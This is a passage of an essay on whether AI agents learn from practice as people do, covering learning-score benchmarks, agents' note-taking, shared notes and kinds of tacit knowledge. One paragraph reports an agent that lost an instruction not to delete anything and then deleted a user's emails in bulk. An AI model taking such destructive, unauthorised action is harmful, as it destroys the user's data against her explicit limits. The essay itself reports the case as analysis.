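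A high score can also come from playing well on the first attempt, so Epoch AI calculates a separate learning score. It runs the model again with only two attempts, tells it to score as highly as possible straight away, and subtracts this score from the score with ten attempts. In July this difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. More recently, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten attempts, almost as much as people do.

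Epoch AI recruited the 13 people behind the human figures through its staff's contacts and paid them $30 an hour. It compared their final two attempts with their first two, which didn't count towards their score. If some people used those unscored games to explore, the comparison would exaggerate how much they learned, and the models may be even closer to people than it suggests.

These results are a serious problem for the stronger reading of Lee's argument. The models' weights didn't change between games, so the models had only their notes and automatic summaries of what had happened. Yet they learned nearly as much as people who also had hunches from ten games of play. For this game at least, either most of what practice teaches can be written down, or the models made up for the rest in other ways.

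Learning in an office is harder than learning in the game, where the rules are fixed and the player soon finds out whether a plan has worked. An employee who annoys a client may not hear about it until the contract comes up for renewal. The test is also short. An experienced person takes two to four hours per attempt, so ten attempts take 20 to 40 hours, about as long as one of Lee's temps would stay.

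GPT-6 Astra also does well on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* measures how much experience Astra needed by counting its actions, and finds that it took fewer than the human baseline. The comparison covers only the levels Astra completed, so it leaves out those where it failed to learn enough.

### What gets lost in the notes

Agents rely on their notes to learn, so bad notes limit their learning. Auditors who examined EBR-bench in July found that agents left contradictions uncorrected and filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is testing. It has since found that more capable models take better notes.

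Summaries can also drop something essential. Lee describes a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion without deleting any. The instruction not to delete was lost when the system condensed its earlier messages, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk. OpenAI has introduced an experimental feature that should prevent some of these accidents by letting Astra search earlier messages and results for details that its notes missed. The feature can't recover instructions that nobody gave because everybody assumed them.

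One advantage of notes over human experience is that agents can share them. *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026) reports that four Gemini 4 agents defeated the dragon at the end of the video game Minecraft without human help by sharing tips and telling each other about threats and mistakes. Minecraft is one of the most written-about games in the world, so this is weak evidence that agents can learn things nobody has written down. But if one agent in a company of 10,000 found out which client list was out of date, all the others could know a minute later.

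Experience can also lose its value when the workplace changes. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents more tools, skills and specialist helper agents in stages, over 802 tasks. Agents sometimes became worse at tasks they had already solved because they had more options. In the worst case, performance on the earlier tasks fell by 34.7%. Letting agents build up experience as they worked helped only inconsistently. Most offices change their software every few years, and their staff seldom forget how to do their jobs as a result.

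### Which kind of tacit knowledge is left

The remedies suit Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge to very different degrees.

| Kind | Most promising remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Relational: people could say it but don't | Asking staff, handbooks, agents' notes | Helps, but agents still make other errors |
| Somatic: bodily skill | Video, and practice with a body | Images help with how things look, less with movement |
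| Collective: it belongs to a group | Taking part in the group over time | No direct test |

Relational knowledge is the easiest to supply. Complete requirements helped the agents in *SWE-CoWork* pass more tests, and notes helped the agents in EBR-bench reach more objectives. The main difficulty is finding out what people haven't mentioned. Somatic knowledge is harder to supply, but an agent that works through a computer needs very little of it.

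There is no tested way to supply collective knowledge. The support studies come closest, since knowing how to speak to an unhappy customer is partly a matter of shared standards, and an assistant may have passed some of that on. But the assistant learned from past judgements, and a group's standards change. A joke that suited the team in March may be unacceptable after redundancies in June, and nobody will announce the change. People keep up because they are there and colleagues correct them with a look or a silence.

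An agent with a good memory might keep up too. The Google agent that shared an unfinished poster had spent five months on real teams, but the study wasn't designed to test whether its judgement improved. Researchers could test this directly by putting an agent and a human newcomer on the same team for six months. They would then show both 50 new drafts, ask which ones the team would be willing to send, and compare their answers with the team's.
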